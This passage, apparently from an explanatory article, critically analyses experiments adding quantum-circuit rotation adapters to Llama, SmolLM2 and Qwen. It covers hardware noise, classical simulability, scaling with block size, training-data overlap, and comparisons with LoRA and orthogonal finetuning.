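| 01 | 0.400 | 0.401 | 0.404 | ±0.005 |
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.401 | 0.404 | ±0.005 |
| 11 | 0.200 | 0.204 | 0.208 | ±0.005 |

The errors bring the four numbers slightly closer together. The smallest number changes most in relative terms, by about 4%, and the largest changes by less than 1%.

With errors of this kind, Llama's perplexity on WikiText was 8.759 instead of 8.752. That difference of 0.007 is about 6% of the adapter's 0.125 gain. On this estimate, nearly all of the improvement would survive on real hardware. (Circuits with three or more qubits fare far worse.)

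The estimate could be too optimistic. The team checked its noise model against another simulation, IBM's FakeFez, which imitates a different Heron chip. Amoussou and colleagues later compared simulated errors with real ones on the processor that Multiverse had used for Llama. Their measured values were off by 0.051 to 0.054 on average, while a detailed simulation had predicted 0.015 and a simpler one 0.026. The real errors were therefore 2 to 3.6 times as large as predicted.

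Their circuits had eight qubits and 28 two-qubit gates, while Llama's had two qubits and three such gates, so the simulation may be more accurate for Llama's adapter. If the real errors for Llama were also 3.6 times as large as the simulated ones, the damage to perplexity would be about 0.025, or a fifth of the gain, assuming it grew in proportion to the error. It would be about 0.09, or nearly three quarters of the gain, if it grew with the square of the error, as damage from small random disturbances often does.

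The SmolLM2 results are another reason for caution. With two-qubit adapters in front of all 210 of its projection matrices, the model had a perplexity of 34.68 without errors. The methods section reports 34.92 with errors and gives the change as 0.02, but the difference is 0.24. Elsewhere the paper reports 45.50 for what appears to be the same set-up, far worse than the 35.31 of the compressed model without adapters. The 45.50 result used only 1,024 shots, which may explain much of the gap, but the paper does not give the number of shots for the 34.92 result. Errors can also build up far more across 210 adapters than in Llama's single adapter.

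### Why the circuits are easy to simulate

An ordinary computer can simulate each circuit with sixteen multiplications, so all 1,024 circuits for one token take 16,384. A processor core that does a billion multiplications per second would finish them in about 16 millionths of a second. The value projection that follows takes about 4.2 million multiplications, so the adapter adds 0.4% to the work of that step.

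Running 64 pairs at once doesn't make the simulation much harder. Simulation becomes difficult when many qubits are *entangled*, meaning their joint state can't be described as a separate state for each qubit. A general state of 128 entangled qubits has 2<sup>128</sup> amplitudes, about 340 trillion trillion trillion. Llama's circuits entangle qubits only within a pair, so 64 pairs have just 64 × 4 = 256 amplitudes in total.

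Jozsa and Linden proved a general version of this in *On the role of entanglement in quantum computational speed-up*. If a quantum computation never entangles more than a fixed number of qubits together, an ordinary computer can simulate it with resources that grow only polynomially, however many qubits it uses. They note that the same applies to a collection of small quantum processors that exchange only ordinary data. Multiverse's set-up is very similar, since each pair of qubits acts as a tiny processor and software handles everything between the pairs. A chip with a million qubits would run more pairs at once but could not give this adapter an exponential advantage over an ordinary computer.

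The paper also analyzes all 1,024 blocks as a single operation on 12 qubits, where ten qubits record which group is being processed and two hold that group's numbers. This operation would entangle the ten qubits with the two, which makes the adapter look more entangled than it was on the processor. The processor never ran the 12-qubit operation, which is a mathematical description of the trained matrices. It ran two-qubit circuits, and software kept track of the groups. Even the 12-qubit version would have only 4,096 amplitudes, which any laptop can handle.

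The hardware run therefore tested the quantum computer against an answer that ordinary computers can already calculate. The chip's errors were small enough for the model to answer both questions correctly. However, the run cannot show that Llama needed a quantum computer to improve, because the simulated adapter improves it just as much, or slightly more by the team's estimate.

A stronger hardware test would measure how much the circuits' output mattered. Amoussou and colleagues ran such a test, using their quantum module for each of 15 generated tokens on two prompts. With the real hardware output, the model's top choice matched the unmodified model's for every token of one answer and all but two tokens of the other, as it did in an error-free simulation. When they replaced the circuits' output with their input, the matches fell to one and zero, showing that the model's choices depended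 on the chip's output.

Removing the circuits' output from Llama in the same way would restore the base model, which got both questions wrong. A more useful comparison would be to run the same number of gates on the chip with their angles set to leave the input unchanged. Llama would then receive the hardware's errors without the learned rotation. The base model was close to undecided on the astronomy question, so errors alone might change its answer. At the speed the team reported, running this test once on each question would take less than nine hours.

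## Do larger quantum blocks give larger gains?

Larger blocks give larger gains in simulation, but they also have far more trained parameters, and nobody has run a block larger than two qubits on the quantum processor. For Llama, Aizpurua and colleagues replaced the 1,024 small blocks with a single rotation of all 4,096 numbers. The gain roughly doubled, from 0.125 to 0.259 points of perplexity, while the parameter count rose from 6,144 to about 8.4 million.

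Most of the evidence on block size comes from the smaller model, SmolLM2. Multiverse's team used a 135-million-parameter version, which has 30 layers and represents each token as 576 numbers. Hugging Face's *SmolLM2* (2025) describes the family's main model, which has 1.7 billion parameters.

### From 135 million parameters to 94.8 million and back

The team first deliberately degraded SmolLM2 by shrinking it to 94.8 million parameters with CompactifAI, the company's compression method, which raised its WikiText perplexity from 24.10 to 35.31. It then put an adapter in front of each of the 210 projection matrices and trained the adapters to recover some of the lost performance. Llama had no such loss to recover, so the size of these gains is weak evidence of what larger blocks would do for an intact model.

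| Block size | Qubits | Adapter parameters | Perplexity | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapters | – | 0 | 35.31 | 0% |
| 4×4 | 2 | 189,000 | 34.68 | 6% |
| 8×8 | 3 | 442,000 | 34.38 | 8% |
| 16×16 | 4 | 948,000 | 34.01 | 12% |
| 64×64 | 6 | 3.98 million | 32.88 | 22% |
| 256×256 | 8 | 20.8 million | 31.25 | 36% |
| 1,024×1,024 | 10 | 110.0 million | 30.05 | 47% |
| Full width of each matrix | 9–10 | 39.8 million | 29.94 | 48% |

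The full-width blocks rotate 384 to 896 numbers, depending on the matrix. The ten-qubit blocks have more parameters because each covers 1,024 numbers, more than any of the matrices takes as input.

Adding 39.8 million adapter parameters to the compressed model brings it to 134.6 million, almost exactly the size of the original model. Its perplexity is then 29.94, against 24.10 for the original. On an ordinary computer, the original is the better choice, since it predicts text better and takes about the same memory. The compressed model with adapters could be worth using only if a quantum circuit could represent the large rotations with far fewer parameters.

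Returns also diminish quickly. One two-qubit adapter with 864 parameters lowered perplexity to about 34.9, and two-qubit adapters in all 210 places lowered it only to 34.68. Going from two-qubit to full-width blocks multiplied the parameters by 210 and the gain by 8.5. In their companion paper on tensor-network disentanglers, Aizpurua and colleagues found the same pattern with a single adapter on compressed SmolLM2. The smallest blocks, with 288 parameters in total, improved perplexity by about 0.25%, and a full-width rotation with 165,600 parameters improved it by about 1.6%.

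Larger blocks may help partly because they have more parameters. The team also trained ordinary matrices, which can stretch and shrink their inputs as well as rotate them. The paper describes the rotations as reaching "comparable perplexity" with half the parameters, and gives an example at eight qubits, where the rotations scored 31.25 and the ordinary matrices 28.83. That 2.42-point gap is almost four times the entire gain from two-qubit blocks. The ordinary matrices also did better at a similar parameter count, reaching a perplexity of 30.15 with 17.5 million parameters, while the rotations needed 20.8 million to reach 31.25.

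Copying the input signs accounts for some of this. Full-width rotations with their true signs reached 27.97, so copying reduced their gain by almost two points, or over a quarter. Copying works around the missing signs at two qubits but hurts performance at ten.

### Random matrices as a control

To check that the adapter had learned something useful, the team replaced it with untrained matrices in front of one projection matrix in the ninth layer.

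| Adapter | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 35.21 |
| Identity | 35.27 |
| Random plus and minus signs | 35.27 ± 0.00 |
| Random numbers | 38.38 ± 0.26 |
| Random rotation | 38.93 ± 0.45 |
| Random reordering of the inputs | 41.59 ± 0.53 |
| Trained Cayley adapter | 34.89 |

The random signs are equivalent to the identity because they flip some of the inputs and the sign-copying step then flips them back. This explains why the three runs agree exactly.

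The other random matrices all made the model worse, so training matters. But this experiment can't establish the paper's claim that the improvement is specific to the learned Cayley structure, because the Cayley adapter was the only trained matrix in it. In another experiment, ordinary 4×4 matrices trained in all 210 places reached 34.23, better than the Cayley blocks' 34.68, though with 2.7 times as many parameters.

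A random rotation also probably turns its input much further than an adapter whose training starts at the identity, and that alone could cause some of the damage. Shuffling the trained rotations among the blocks would have been a closer control, because it would keep the size of the rotations and remove only the match between each rotation and its group of inputs.

### The 83% recovery

The paper's abstract lists "83% recovery of compression-induced degradation" among the SmolLM2 results. The figure is for the full-width adapters on LAMBADA, which tests last-word prediction. No WikiText result comes close.

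| Test | Original | Compressed | With full-width adapters | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText perplexity | 24.10 | 35.31 | 29.94 | 48% |
| LAMBADA perplexity | 25.42 | 272.18 | 46.20 | 92% |
| HellaSwag accuracy | 43.0% | 32.8% | 35.3% | 25% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 11.5% | 5.6% | 6.7% | 19% |

The calculation behind the 83% seems to be (272.18 − 46.20) / 272.18, which is the fall in perplexity as a share of the compressed model's score. That is a reduction of 83%, not a recovery of 83%. Recovery should compare the fall with what compression had added:

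(272.18 − 46.20) / (272.18 − 25.42) = 92%

So the paper understates this result. But 92% overstates the recovery, because perplexity exaggerates differences between bad scores. The adapters recovered 75% of the lost performance on LAMBADA and 43% on WikiText when measured by the average logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right word. LAMBADA perplexity was still 82% higher afterward than the original model's.

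The accuracy scores recovered much less. MMLU and BoolQ can't show any recovery, because MMLU stayed near chance throughout and compression had not lowered the BoolQ score. The choice of LAMBADA for the abstract therefore matters more than the arithmetic slip. The paper gives no LAMBADA score for the two-qubit blocks, the only ones the hardware can run.

### Wins in arithmetic

The paper lists six questions that the adapted SmolLM2 answered correctly but the original and compressed models both got wrong: 2 + 2, 7 × 6, 7 × 4, 13 + 6, 22 − 14 and the square root of 169. For example, the original model gave 36 for 7 × 6 and 29 for 13 + 6.

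A second table, of answers generated on the quantum processor, contradicts the first of these six wins. In that table, the original model is marked correct on 2 + 2, but in the list of six it "rambles, never says 4". Different prompts or random sampling could explain the discrepancy, but the paper mentions neither. If the original model can answer the question, the adapter only restored an ability that compression had removed, and five wins over both models remain. The hardware runs in the second table used a single layer's 144 blocks per token. With adapters in all 210 places, each token would need about 640 packed circuits, which would take roughly two hours at the speed of the Llama run.

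Aizpurua and colleagues suggest that compression may have distorted numbers that arithmetic depends on and that the rotations realigned them. They also note that about 6% of the training text was mathematics. The training text is the better explanation for these six questions. The uncompressed model also got them wrong (except, perhaps, 2 + 2), so repairing compression damage would not be enough to get them right. Some of the mathematics came from FineMath, which Hugging Face had built for SmolLM2. A score on a few hundred sums would show whether arithmetic improved, but the paper doesn't include one.

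### Hardware errors beyond two qubits

Borja Aizpurua told Live Science that the adapters are small because bigger circuits bring more noise. To measure the added noise, the team compiled rotations of each size exactly into the chip's gates, then simulated the 210-adapter model with the chip's error rates and 1,024 shots per circuit.

| Qubits | Two-qubit gates per circuit | Combined gate error | Perplexity without errors | Perplexity with errors |
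|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.2% | 34.68 | 45.50 |
| 3 | 45 | 11.9% | 34.38 | 1,189 |
| 4 | 273 | 51.8% | 34.01 | 2.3 million |
| 5 | 1,331 | 96.9% | 33.50 | 49 million |
| 8 | 91,000 | About 100% | 31.25 | 82 million |

The model can no longer produce coherent language with three-qubit blocks, and it outputs random tokens with four-qubit blocks. The cause is the number of gates, which roughly quadruples with each added qubit in the larger circuits. Each two-qubit gate fails 0.178% of the time, so the probability that all 273 two-qubit gates in a four-qubit circuit work is 0.99822<sup>273</sup>, or 61.5%. With errors in the single-qubit gates included, the probability that the whole circuit works is about 48%.

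Better compilation would help, but only a little. Wierichs, Kottmann and Killoran (2025), in *Unitary synthesis with optimal brick wall circuits*, give a lower limit on the number of two-qubit gates in a circuit that can produce any rotation of 2<sup>n</sup> real numbers:

½ × [2<sup>n</sup>(2<sup>n</sup> − 1)/2 − n], rounded up

The minimum number of two-qubit gates comes from counting adjustable angles. The circuit starts with one angle per qubit, each two-qubit gate adds up to two more, and the total must be at least the number of free parameters in the rotation. This requires at least 13 gates for three qubits and 58 for four. Multiverse's circuits use 45 and 273, though these also load the data. With 58 gates, a four-qubit rotation would have a total two-qubit gate error of about 10%, slightly more than the 8% in the three-qubit circuits that already failed. An ideal compiler would therefore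 allow blocks about one qubit larger at a similar error.

A single three-qubit adapter might still work, because errors would not build up as they do across 210 adapters. The team did not report testing one on its own.

The paper gives three conflicting figures for the damage that errors do at two qubits. A rise of 0.02 would mean that they do almost no harm. A perplexity of 34.92 would mean that they cancel 38% of the adapters' gain but leave the model better than it was without adapters. A perplexity of 45.50 would make the model ten points worse than it was without adapters, so the set-up would already fail at the size the hardware can run.

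In the nine-adapter sign test, 1,024 shots added 0.78 to perplexity, and 8,192 shots added 0.05. If the increase is proportional to the number of adapters, 210 adapters would add about 18 points at 1,024 shots and 1.2 points at 8,192. This extrapolation is rough, but even the smaller figure is nearly twice the 0.63-point gain from two-qubit blocks, so the 34.92 result may have needed considerably more than 8,192 shots.

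### The scaling argument

Aizpurua and colleagues base their case for larger quantum computers on parameter counts. A general rotation of 2<sup>n</sup> numbers has 2<sup>n</sup>(2<sup>n</sup> − 1)/2 free parameters, or about 524,000 for ten qubits. A *brickwork* circuit, which applies gates to neighbouring pairs of qubits in alternating layers, has far fewer. Its parameter count grows only with the number of qubits times the number of layers, so ten qubits and 200 layers need about 2,000. Aizpurua and colleagues call this a "compressed parameterisation" and conclude that quantum hardware could supply large rotations without the memory they would otherwise take. Multiverse Computing's claim on its page that quantum circuits can improve a model "in a scalable way" depends on an argument of this kind.

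But a circuit with 2,000 parameters can't produce every rotation that 524,000 parameters can describe. The rotations it can reach form a set with at most 2,000 dimensions, in a space that has about 524,000, just as a traveller who can change only their longitude stays on one circle of the globe. *Linear growth of quantum circuit complexity* (2021) calls the dimension of this set the circuit's accessible dimension. By the formula of Wierichs and colleagues, reaching every ten-qubit rotation takes at least 261,883 two-qubit gates, while 200 layers of brickwork contain about 900. A circuit long enough to reach them all would have as many parameters as the general rotation, so it would no longer save any.

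A small family of rotations can still contain the useful ones. Wierichs and colleagues point out that most gates in quantum algorithms belong to such small families, and Llama's 1,024 small blocks are a tiny part of all possible rotations of 4,096 numbers. The important question is whether a short circuit can produce something close to the full-width rotations that brought SmolLM2 to 29.94. Those rotations used all 39.8 million of their parameters, so the paper's evidence for large gains does not come from the small circuits it argues for.

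### Approximate compilation

The proposed way to connect the two is *approximate compilation*. A programmer chooses a circuit short enough for the hardware and adjusts its angles until it comes as close as possible to the target rotation. *Escaping barren plateaus in approximate quantum compiling* (2022) describes this as trading accuracy for a shallower circuit, and cites a result that generic quantum operations are hard even to approximate. Exact compilation doesn't avoid the problem, since *Best Approximate Quantum Compiling Problems* (2021) notes that the gate count for an arbitrary operation grows in proportion to 4<sup>n</sup>.

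The trained rotations are not generic, which counts in the paper's favour. The team split the qubits of each rotation into two groups and measured how strongly the rotation links them. The links were only 5% to 8% of the maximum for a random rotation when measured by entropy, but they were substantial when measured by the number of separate terms needed to describe them, which was 84 to 201 on average.

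Low entropy could mean that the rotations are simple, or just that they stayed near the identity, where training started. If they stayed near the identity, a circuit that did nothing could approximate them closely yet leave perplexity at 35.31, because all of the gain comes from the small difference between the rotations and the identity. Perplexity after compilation is therefore the test that matters, and the team has not reported compiling any of these rotations.

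The nearest evidence comes from the companion paper, where Aizpurua and colleagues used circuits to simplify one of SmolLM2's weight matrices. A single layer of large gates, acting on ten qubits on one side and eight on the other, removed nearly all of the entanglement, reducing the entropy from about 2.9 to about 0.07. With circuits of two-qubit gates, the entropy stayed close to 2.9 even after 35 layers. However, the large gates become deep circuits on real hardware. A weight matrix is also a different target from a trained rotation, but the result suggests that short circuits of small gates do not work nearly as well as large gates.

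A more direct experiment would be to skip the compilation and train the 2,000 angles themselves. Circuits of that size in all 210 places would have about 420,000 parameters, close to the 442,000 of the three-qubit blocks, which reached a perplexity of 34.38. A much lower perplexity would show that wide circuits use their parameters better than narrow blocks do.

### Compact rotations on ordinary computers

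That experiment doesn't need a quantum computer. An ordinary processor can easily store 2,000 angles, and applying 900 two-qubit gates to 1,024 amplitudes takes about 3.7 million multiplications. *Quantum-PEFT* (Koike-Akino, Tonin and colleagues, 2025) already trains adapters this way, building large rotations from simulated brickwork circuits. Its formula gives 1,810 parameters for ten qubits and 200 layers. Its adapters performed about as well as LoRA, a standard classical adapter, with 5 to 25 times fewer parameters.

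Circuits may even be a good way to organise a small number of parameters. In *SQUARE*, Roh, Ahn and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-qubit circuit with 12 angles to process a language model's outputs. On tasks with artificial labels, it reached 75.7% accuracy, against 72.7% for a classical design that also had 12 mixing parameters. The circuit had no accuracy advantage on the tasks' original labels. They then rewrote the trained circuit as classical software with the same outputs.

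Rotations can also be compact without imitating quantum circuits. *Parameter-Efficient Orthogonal Finetuning via Butterfly Factorization* (2023) builds a rotation that mixes all d of its inputs from about ½ × d × log<sub>2</sub>d parameters. For 1,024 inputs, that is about 5,120 parameters, or about a hundredth of what a general rotation needs.

A quantum processor would offer something a simulator can't once circuits became too large to simulate, but this adapter design can't reach that size. Twelve qubits are enough for Llama's full width, and a layer four times as wide would need only 14. The non-quantum part of the model already stores every number those qubits would hold. Amoussou and colleagues use circuits that encode data differently and could in principle grow further, but they too say that the saving at today's sizes is in "parameter counts alone".

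Reading the results would also become slower, even on a chip without errors. A two-qubit circuit divides its 8,192 shots among four outcomes, which is enough to estimate a typical amplitude to within about 1%. A ten-qubit circuit divides the same number among 1,024 outcomes, about eight shots each, and the typical error rises to 18%. Matching the two-qubit circuit's precision would take about 2.8 million shots.

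## Would a classical adapter trained on the same text do as well?

A classical adapter trained on the same text would probably do as well, but Multiverse's team did not test this on Llama. Aizpurua and colleagues compared the Cayley adapter with no adapter and with two adapters more than a thousand times larger, but they did not train a classical adapter of similar size on the same text.

The quantum computer did not cause the 1.4% drop in perplexity, because ordinary computers calculated the improved score. The drop did require extra training, because an untrained Cayley adapter leaves the model unchanged. It is less clear whether the adapter had to use rotations, or whether training a few thousand new parameters of some other kind on the same text would have lowered perplexity just as much.

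### The training text

The adapter's 2 billion tokens of training text came from ten public datasets:

| Type of text | Datasets | Share | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educational web pages | FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Edu | 58% | 1.16 billion |
| Encyclopedia articles | English Wikipedia | 22% | 440 million |
| Conversations and instructions | smoltalk, UltraChat | 10% | 200 million |
| Mathematics | FineMath, Infi-MM-WebMath | 6% | 120 million |
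| Textbook-style text written by AI | Cosmopedia | 2% | 40 million |
| Reading-comprehension questions | SQuAD, BoolQ | 2% | 40 million |

More than a fifth of the training text was therefore the same kind of writing as WikiText's test articles. The passages in SQuAD and BoolQ also come from Wikipedia.

The base model received none of this training. Llama's pretrained version predicts WikiText better than the Instruct version, though the size of the gap is uncertain because the two scores come from different teams. An adapter trained mostly on web pages and encyclopedia articles may move the Instruct version part of the way back toward the pretrained one, and any trainable component could do that. If this explains the gain, the same adapter should help the pretrained version much less, but the team did not test this.

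Training on text that resembles the test can produce gains far larger than 1.4%. In *QEA*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues trained several kinds of adapter on WikiText's own training articles. LoRA, the most widely used classical kind, lowered the original LLaMA 7B's perplexity on WikiText-2 from 18.73 to 11.51, a drop of 39%, and Llama 3.2 1B's by 60%. Those adapters had millions of parameters and were trained on text much closer to the test, so the figures don't predict what an adapter with 6,144 parameters would achieve. However, they show that large gains on WikiText don't require a quantum component.

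### Overlap with the test articles

If the training text included some of the test articles, the adapter could have an unfair advantage. Aizpurua and colleagues report no check for this, but some of the same researchers did check in their November follow-up, which used a similar mixture of text. There, Amoussou and colleagues searched their training text for every run of 13 consecutive words in the WikiText-2 test set and found none of the 205,974 runs. For C4, the web text they used as a second test, they found 17 of 361,957.

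That result covers only the training sample, which had at most 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 10 million tokens. The full Wikipedia collection behind the sample contained about 18,500 (9.0%) of the test's 13-word runs. Unrelated articles rarely share 13 words in a row, so most of these matches probably come from copies or later versions of some of the test articles.

The Llama adapter was trained on about 440 million tokens of Wikipedia, more than 40 times the size of the November sample. Its training text may therefore have included some of the test articles, though the adapter is too small to have memorised them. The greater concern is that it learned Wikipedia's general style, which deleting the overlapping articles would not prevent.

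### Larger classical adapters on Llama

The two larger adapters that Aizpurua and colleagues tested went in the same place as the Cayley adapter. One was a single rotation of all 4,096 numbers, again with copied signs. The other was an unconstrained 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. The table also lists three classical adapters that the team did not test:

| Adapter | Trained parameters | WikiText perplexity | Change |
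|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.877 | – |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 5,120 | Not tested | – |
| Cayley adapter | 6,144 | 8.752 | −1.4% |
| Unconstrained 4×4 blocks | 16,384 | Not tested | – |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 81,920 | Not tested | – |
| Full-width rotation | 8.4 million | 8.618 | −2.9% |
| Unconstrained matrix | 16.8 million | 8.585 | −3.3% |

The unconstrained matrix, an entirely classical adapter, had the lowest perplexity of the three. Its gain was 2.3 times the Cayley adapter's, but it needed about 2,730 times as many parameters. The Cayley adapter reached 43% of the larger gain, which the paper describes as "roughly half".

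That is an efficient use of parameters, but almost any small adapter looks efficient next to a very large one, because returns diminish so quickly as parameters are added. In the SmolLM2 results, for example, unconstrained 4×4 blocks, which do not use rotations, achieved 13% of the gain from full-width unconstrained matrices with 0.6% of the parameters.

### LoRA at the same size

The paper also calls its result "an implicitly favourable comparison to LoRA at the parameter budget". It argues that the unconstrained matrix can do everything a LoRA adapter could do in that position, so LoRA should not be able to beat 8.585. The Cayley adapter gets nearly half of the unconstrained matrix's gain with 2,730 times fewer parameters. But that ratio is relative to the unconstrained matrix, and LoRA is designed to avoid training a matrix that large.

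LoRA is short for *low-rank adaptation*. It leaves the weight matrix W unchanged and adds a correction made from two thin matrices, A and B:

y = Wx + B(Ax)

A reduces the input to r numbers, where r is the *rank*, and B expands them to the length of the output. At rank 1, A is a list of weights that produces a single weighted sum of the input, and B is a list. The adapter multiplies B by that sum and adds the result to the output.

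Take a layer with three inputs and two outputs. If A is (0.1, 0, 0.2) and the input is (2, 5, 1), the weighted sum is 0.4. If B is (1, −2), the correction is (0.4, −0.8). This adapter has five parameters, against six for the full matrix, so it saves almost nothing. The saving grows with the size of the layer. Llama's value projection has 4,096 inputs and 1,024 outputs, so a rank-1 adapter has

4,096 + 1,024 = 5,120

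parameters, while the matrix has about 4.2 million. That is 17% fewer parameters than the Cayley adapter. The paper's formula instead applies LoRA to the square 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in front of the value projection, which would take 8,192 parameters at rank 1, a third more than the Cayley adapter. Either way the two methods are about the same size, and the 2,730-fold saving disappears.

Adapters of equal size can perform differently. A rank-1 correction can respond to a pattern spread across all 4,096 inputs, but it can only change the output along one fixed direction. The Cayley adapter makes 1,024 separate small changes, none of which can combine numbers from different groups. Neither method can reproduce the other's changes, so it would take an experiment to find out which one lowers Llama's perplexity more.

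### Orthogonal finetuning

The closest classical counterpart is orthogonal finetuning, which differs from Multiverse's adapter mainly in keeping the true signs of the rotated numbers.

The team in effect ran this method on SmolLM2, in the simulation that compared true signs with copied ones. The classical version, which used true signs, achieved 92% of the gain with the same number of parameters. The remaining difference of 0.05 is smaller than the differences between the paper's baseline scores for the compressed model. This is the most direct evidence that a classical adapter would do as well, though it comes from a small, deliberately damaged model.

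Copying signs removes one reason for using rotations. Rotating a layer's input has the same effect as rotating every row of its weight matrix by the same amount in the opposite direction, which leaves the angles between the rows unchanged. Qiu and colleagues (2023) designed orthogonal finetuning to preserve those angles, because earlier work had linked the way the rows spread out to how well a network handles new data. When the signs are copied, no rotated weight matrix gives the same output, so this argument no longer applies. The adapter still preserves the length of its input, but so would many other operations.

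Studies that compare orthogonal finetuning with LoRA on WikiText-2 disagree about which is better. In each row below, both adapters trained on WikiText-2 itself:

| Model | LoRA | Orthogonal finetuning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.63 | 6.14 | Qiu and colleagues |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.23 | 4.98 | Qiu and colleagues |
| LLaMA 7B | 11.51 | 11.56 | Dong and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.36 | 15.73 | Dong and colleagues |

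The Llama 2 scores are from the 2025 paper by Qiu and colleagues, who used 32×32 blocks and less than half as many parameters as LoRA. With the 7B model's weights stored in 4 bits, LoRA reached 5.74, better than the 6.63 it reached with 16-bit weights. Coarser weights should normally hurt performance, so something else about the training probably caused the improvement, which was larger than the gap between the two methods. All of these adapters have millions of parameters, and no comparable results exist for adapters with a few thousand.

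A classical adapter also has more freedom than a quantum one because it doesn't need exact rotations. Qiu and colleagues replaced the matrix inverse in the Cayley formula with the first few terms of a series, which is faster but only approximately preserves length. *Amortizing Exact Orthogonality* (2026) measures the resulting error and describes how to correct it. It reports that a shorter series scored as well as the default one on six language tasks, with a difference of 0.03 ± 0.05 points. A quantum gate has to preserve length exactly, but there is little sign that language models benefit from this precision.

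### The November follow-up

Amoussou and colleagues ran several of the controls that are missing for Llama, though on a very different quantum component. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a 30-billion-parameter model with 48 layers that represents each token as 2,048 numbers. They removed a whole layer, with its 623 million parameters, and put a small quantum module in its place:

| Part of the module | What it does | Trained parameters |
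|---|---|---|
| Input mixer | Scales the 2,048 numbers, combines them through fixed sums and differences, and scales them again | 4,096 |
| Circuits | Use the mixed numbers as gate angles in 32 circuits of eight qubits each | 6,016 |
| Readout | Converts 64 measured averages per circuit into 64 output numbers | 131,072 |
| Output mixer | Works like the input mixer | 4,096 |
| Gate | Sets how strongly the module's output counts | 1 |

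The circuits contain only 4% of the module's 145,281 parameters. The software also squeezes every number that passes from the input mixer to the circuits into the range from −1 to 1.

Training had two stages, both on ordinary computers. The module first learned to imitate the output of the missing layer. It then trained inside the full model on next-token prediction for 20,000 steps of up to 1,024 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens in total, roughly a hundredth of what the Llama adapter received. The rest of the model stayed frozen.

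The team then tested variants of the module. One of them, "mixers only", had no circuits and no readout, which left 8,193 parameters. Another was an ordinary neural network of nearly the same size as the full module. These are the results for the model's eleventh layer, with perplexity calculated per token:

| Eleventh layer | Trained parameters | WikiText-2 | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layer | 0 | 8.672 | 14.305 |
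| Removed | 0 | 8.791 | 14.432 |
| Mixers only | 8,193 | 8.315 | 13.853 |
| Quantum module | 145,281 | 8.144 | 13.628 |
| Classical network | 142,537 | 7.969 | 13.323 |

Replacing an entire layer with the mixers-only variant, which has 8,193 classical parameters, improved the model's predictions of Wikipedia text by 4.1%. That is almost three times the improvement the Cayley adapter achieved on Llama with a similar number of parameters, and two thirds of the improvement from the full quantum module. The mixers-only figure comes from a single training run, but the variant also beat the original model when it replaced two or four neighbouring layers.

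The authors urge caution about such gains because of what they call a *training asymmetry*, in which each replacement received 20,000 steps of extra training and the original model received none. They did not fine-tune the original model on the same text, so they do not claim that any of their modules makes the model more capable. The Llama experiment has the same asymmetry, with far more training for the adapter.

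The mixers lowered perplexity by 4.1% on WikiText-2 and by 3.2% on C4, so most of the effect was not specific to Wikipedia. Qwen's model is instruction-tuned, like the Llama in the May experiment, and both gains would fit a partial return to predicting plain text. There is no C4 score for the adapted Llama.

### Circuits without entanglement or training

The eleventh layer is a lenient test because removing it does little damage. Removing the second layer did much more, raising WikiText-2 perplexity from 8.672 to 11.941, and the mixers alone could not repair the damage. In two of three training runs, the mixers-only module ended up with a gate close to zero, so the module had almost no effect.

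The full quantum module did repair most of the damage, averaging 9.309 over three runs. By itself, this looks like good evidence for the quantum circuits. But the mixers-only variant lacks the readout as well as the circuits, so Amoussou and colleagues also changed the circuits while keeping everything else. All the results below use the same random seed:

| Second layer | WikiText-2 | C4 |
|---|---|---|
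| Removed | 11.941 | 18.706 |
| Mixers only | 12.050 | 17.091 |
| Full quantum module | 9.230 | 15.001 |
| Circuits fixed at random angles | 9.077 | 14.449 |
| Circuits fixed at their starting angles | 9.039 | 14.389 |
| Circuits without entanglement | 8.994 | 14.369 |
| Classical network | 8.972 | 14.351 |

Every simplified version beat the full module. Without entangling gates, a classical computer can simulate each qubit separately, so the circuits amount to fairly simple combinations of sines and cosines. With fixed angles, the circuits aren't trained, but they still turn their inputs into a varied set of nonlinear functions, which the readout can combine usefully with its 131,072 trained parameters.

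The differences between the full module and its simplified versions are too large to be explained by the choice of test articles. Variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because the team ran the fixed-angle versions only once. It trained the version without entanglement twice, scoring 8.994 and 9.002, while the full module's three runs ranged from 9.230 to 9.387. The team does not rank the simplified versions and concludes only that the benefit doesn't depend on trained, entangled circuits.

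The classical network beat the full quantum module by 2.9% to 6.7% in all nine comparisons, which covered three training runs and three sets of text. Only the comparisons for one run are statistically clear, because the team did not keep the detailed scores for the others. The two were about equally accurate on six of seven question-answering and reasoning tasks. On the seventh, LAMBADA, the classical network scored 68.4% and the quantum module 66.8%. The team accepts that its quantum module is no more accurate than a classical one of the same size.

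### How far the November results apply to Llama

These results are only indirect evidence about the Cayley adapter, because the two components have little in common:

| | Llama adapter (May) | Qwen module (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Adds a step before one matrix | Replaces a whole layer |
| Circuits per token | 1,024 with two qubits each | 32 with eight qubits each |
| Data enters as | Amplitudes | Gate angles |
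| After measurement | Square roots and copied signs | Trained readout |
| Share of parameters in circuits | 100% | 4% |

The result for untrained circuits cannot apply to the Cayley adapter. When the November team froze its circuits, it could still train the readout and mixers. The Cayley adapter's rotations are its only trainable part, and random rotations made SmolLM2 worse.

The result for entanglement might also apply here, but nobody has tested it. Without entanglement, each block would rotate its two qubits separately and need two parameters instead of six. Aizpurua and colleagues found that all 1,024 trained blocks entangle their qubits, typically with about 21% of the strength of a standard entangling gate. They did not train a version without entanglement, so it is unknown whether the entanglement helps the model.

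The difference in training bears most directly on this question. Both studies compared a component trained on web and encyclopedia text with an instruction-tuned model that received no such training. In November, a classical component with 8,193 parameters produced a larger gain than the one reported for Llama. Removing the eleventh layer had raised perplexity by only 1.4%, so the mixers had little damage to repair, much like an adapter in an intact model.

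### Results in favour of quantum circuits

Other teams have reported that quantum circuits outperform classical alternatives. In *Quantum Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Kim, Mei and colleagues (2025) report accuracy up to 3.14 percentage points higher than a classical model's of comparable size. They work at IonQ, which builds quantum computers. The task was to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. A frozen language model turned each sentence into 768 numbers, and a small trained component, called a *head*, used them to classify the sentence.

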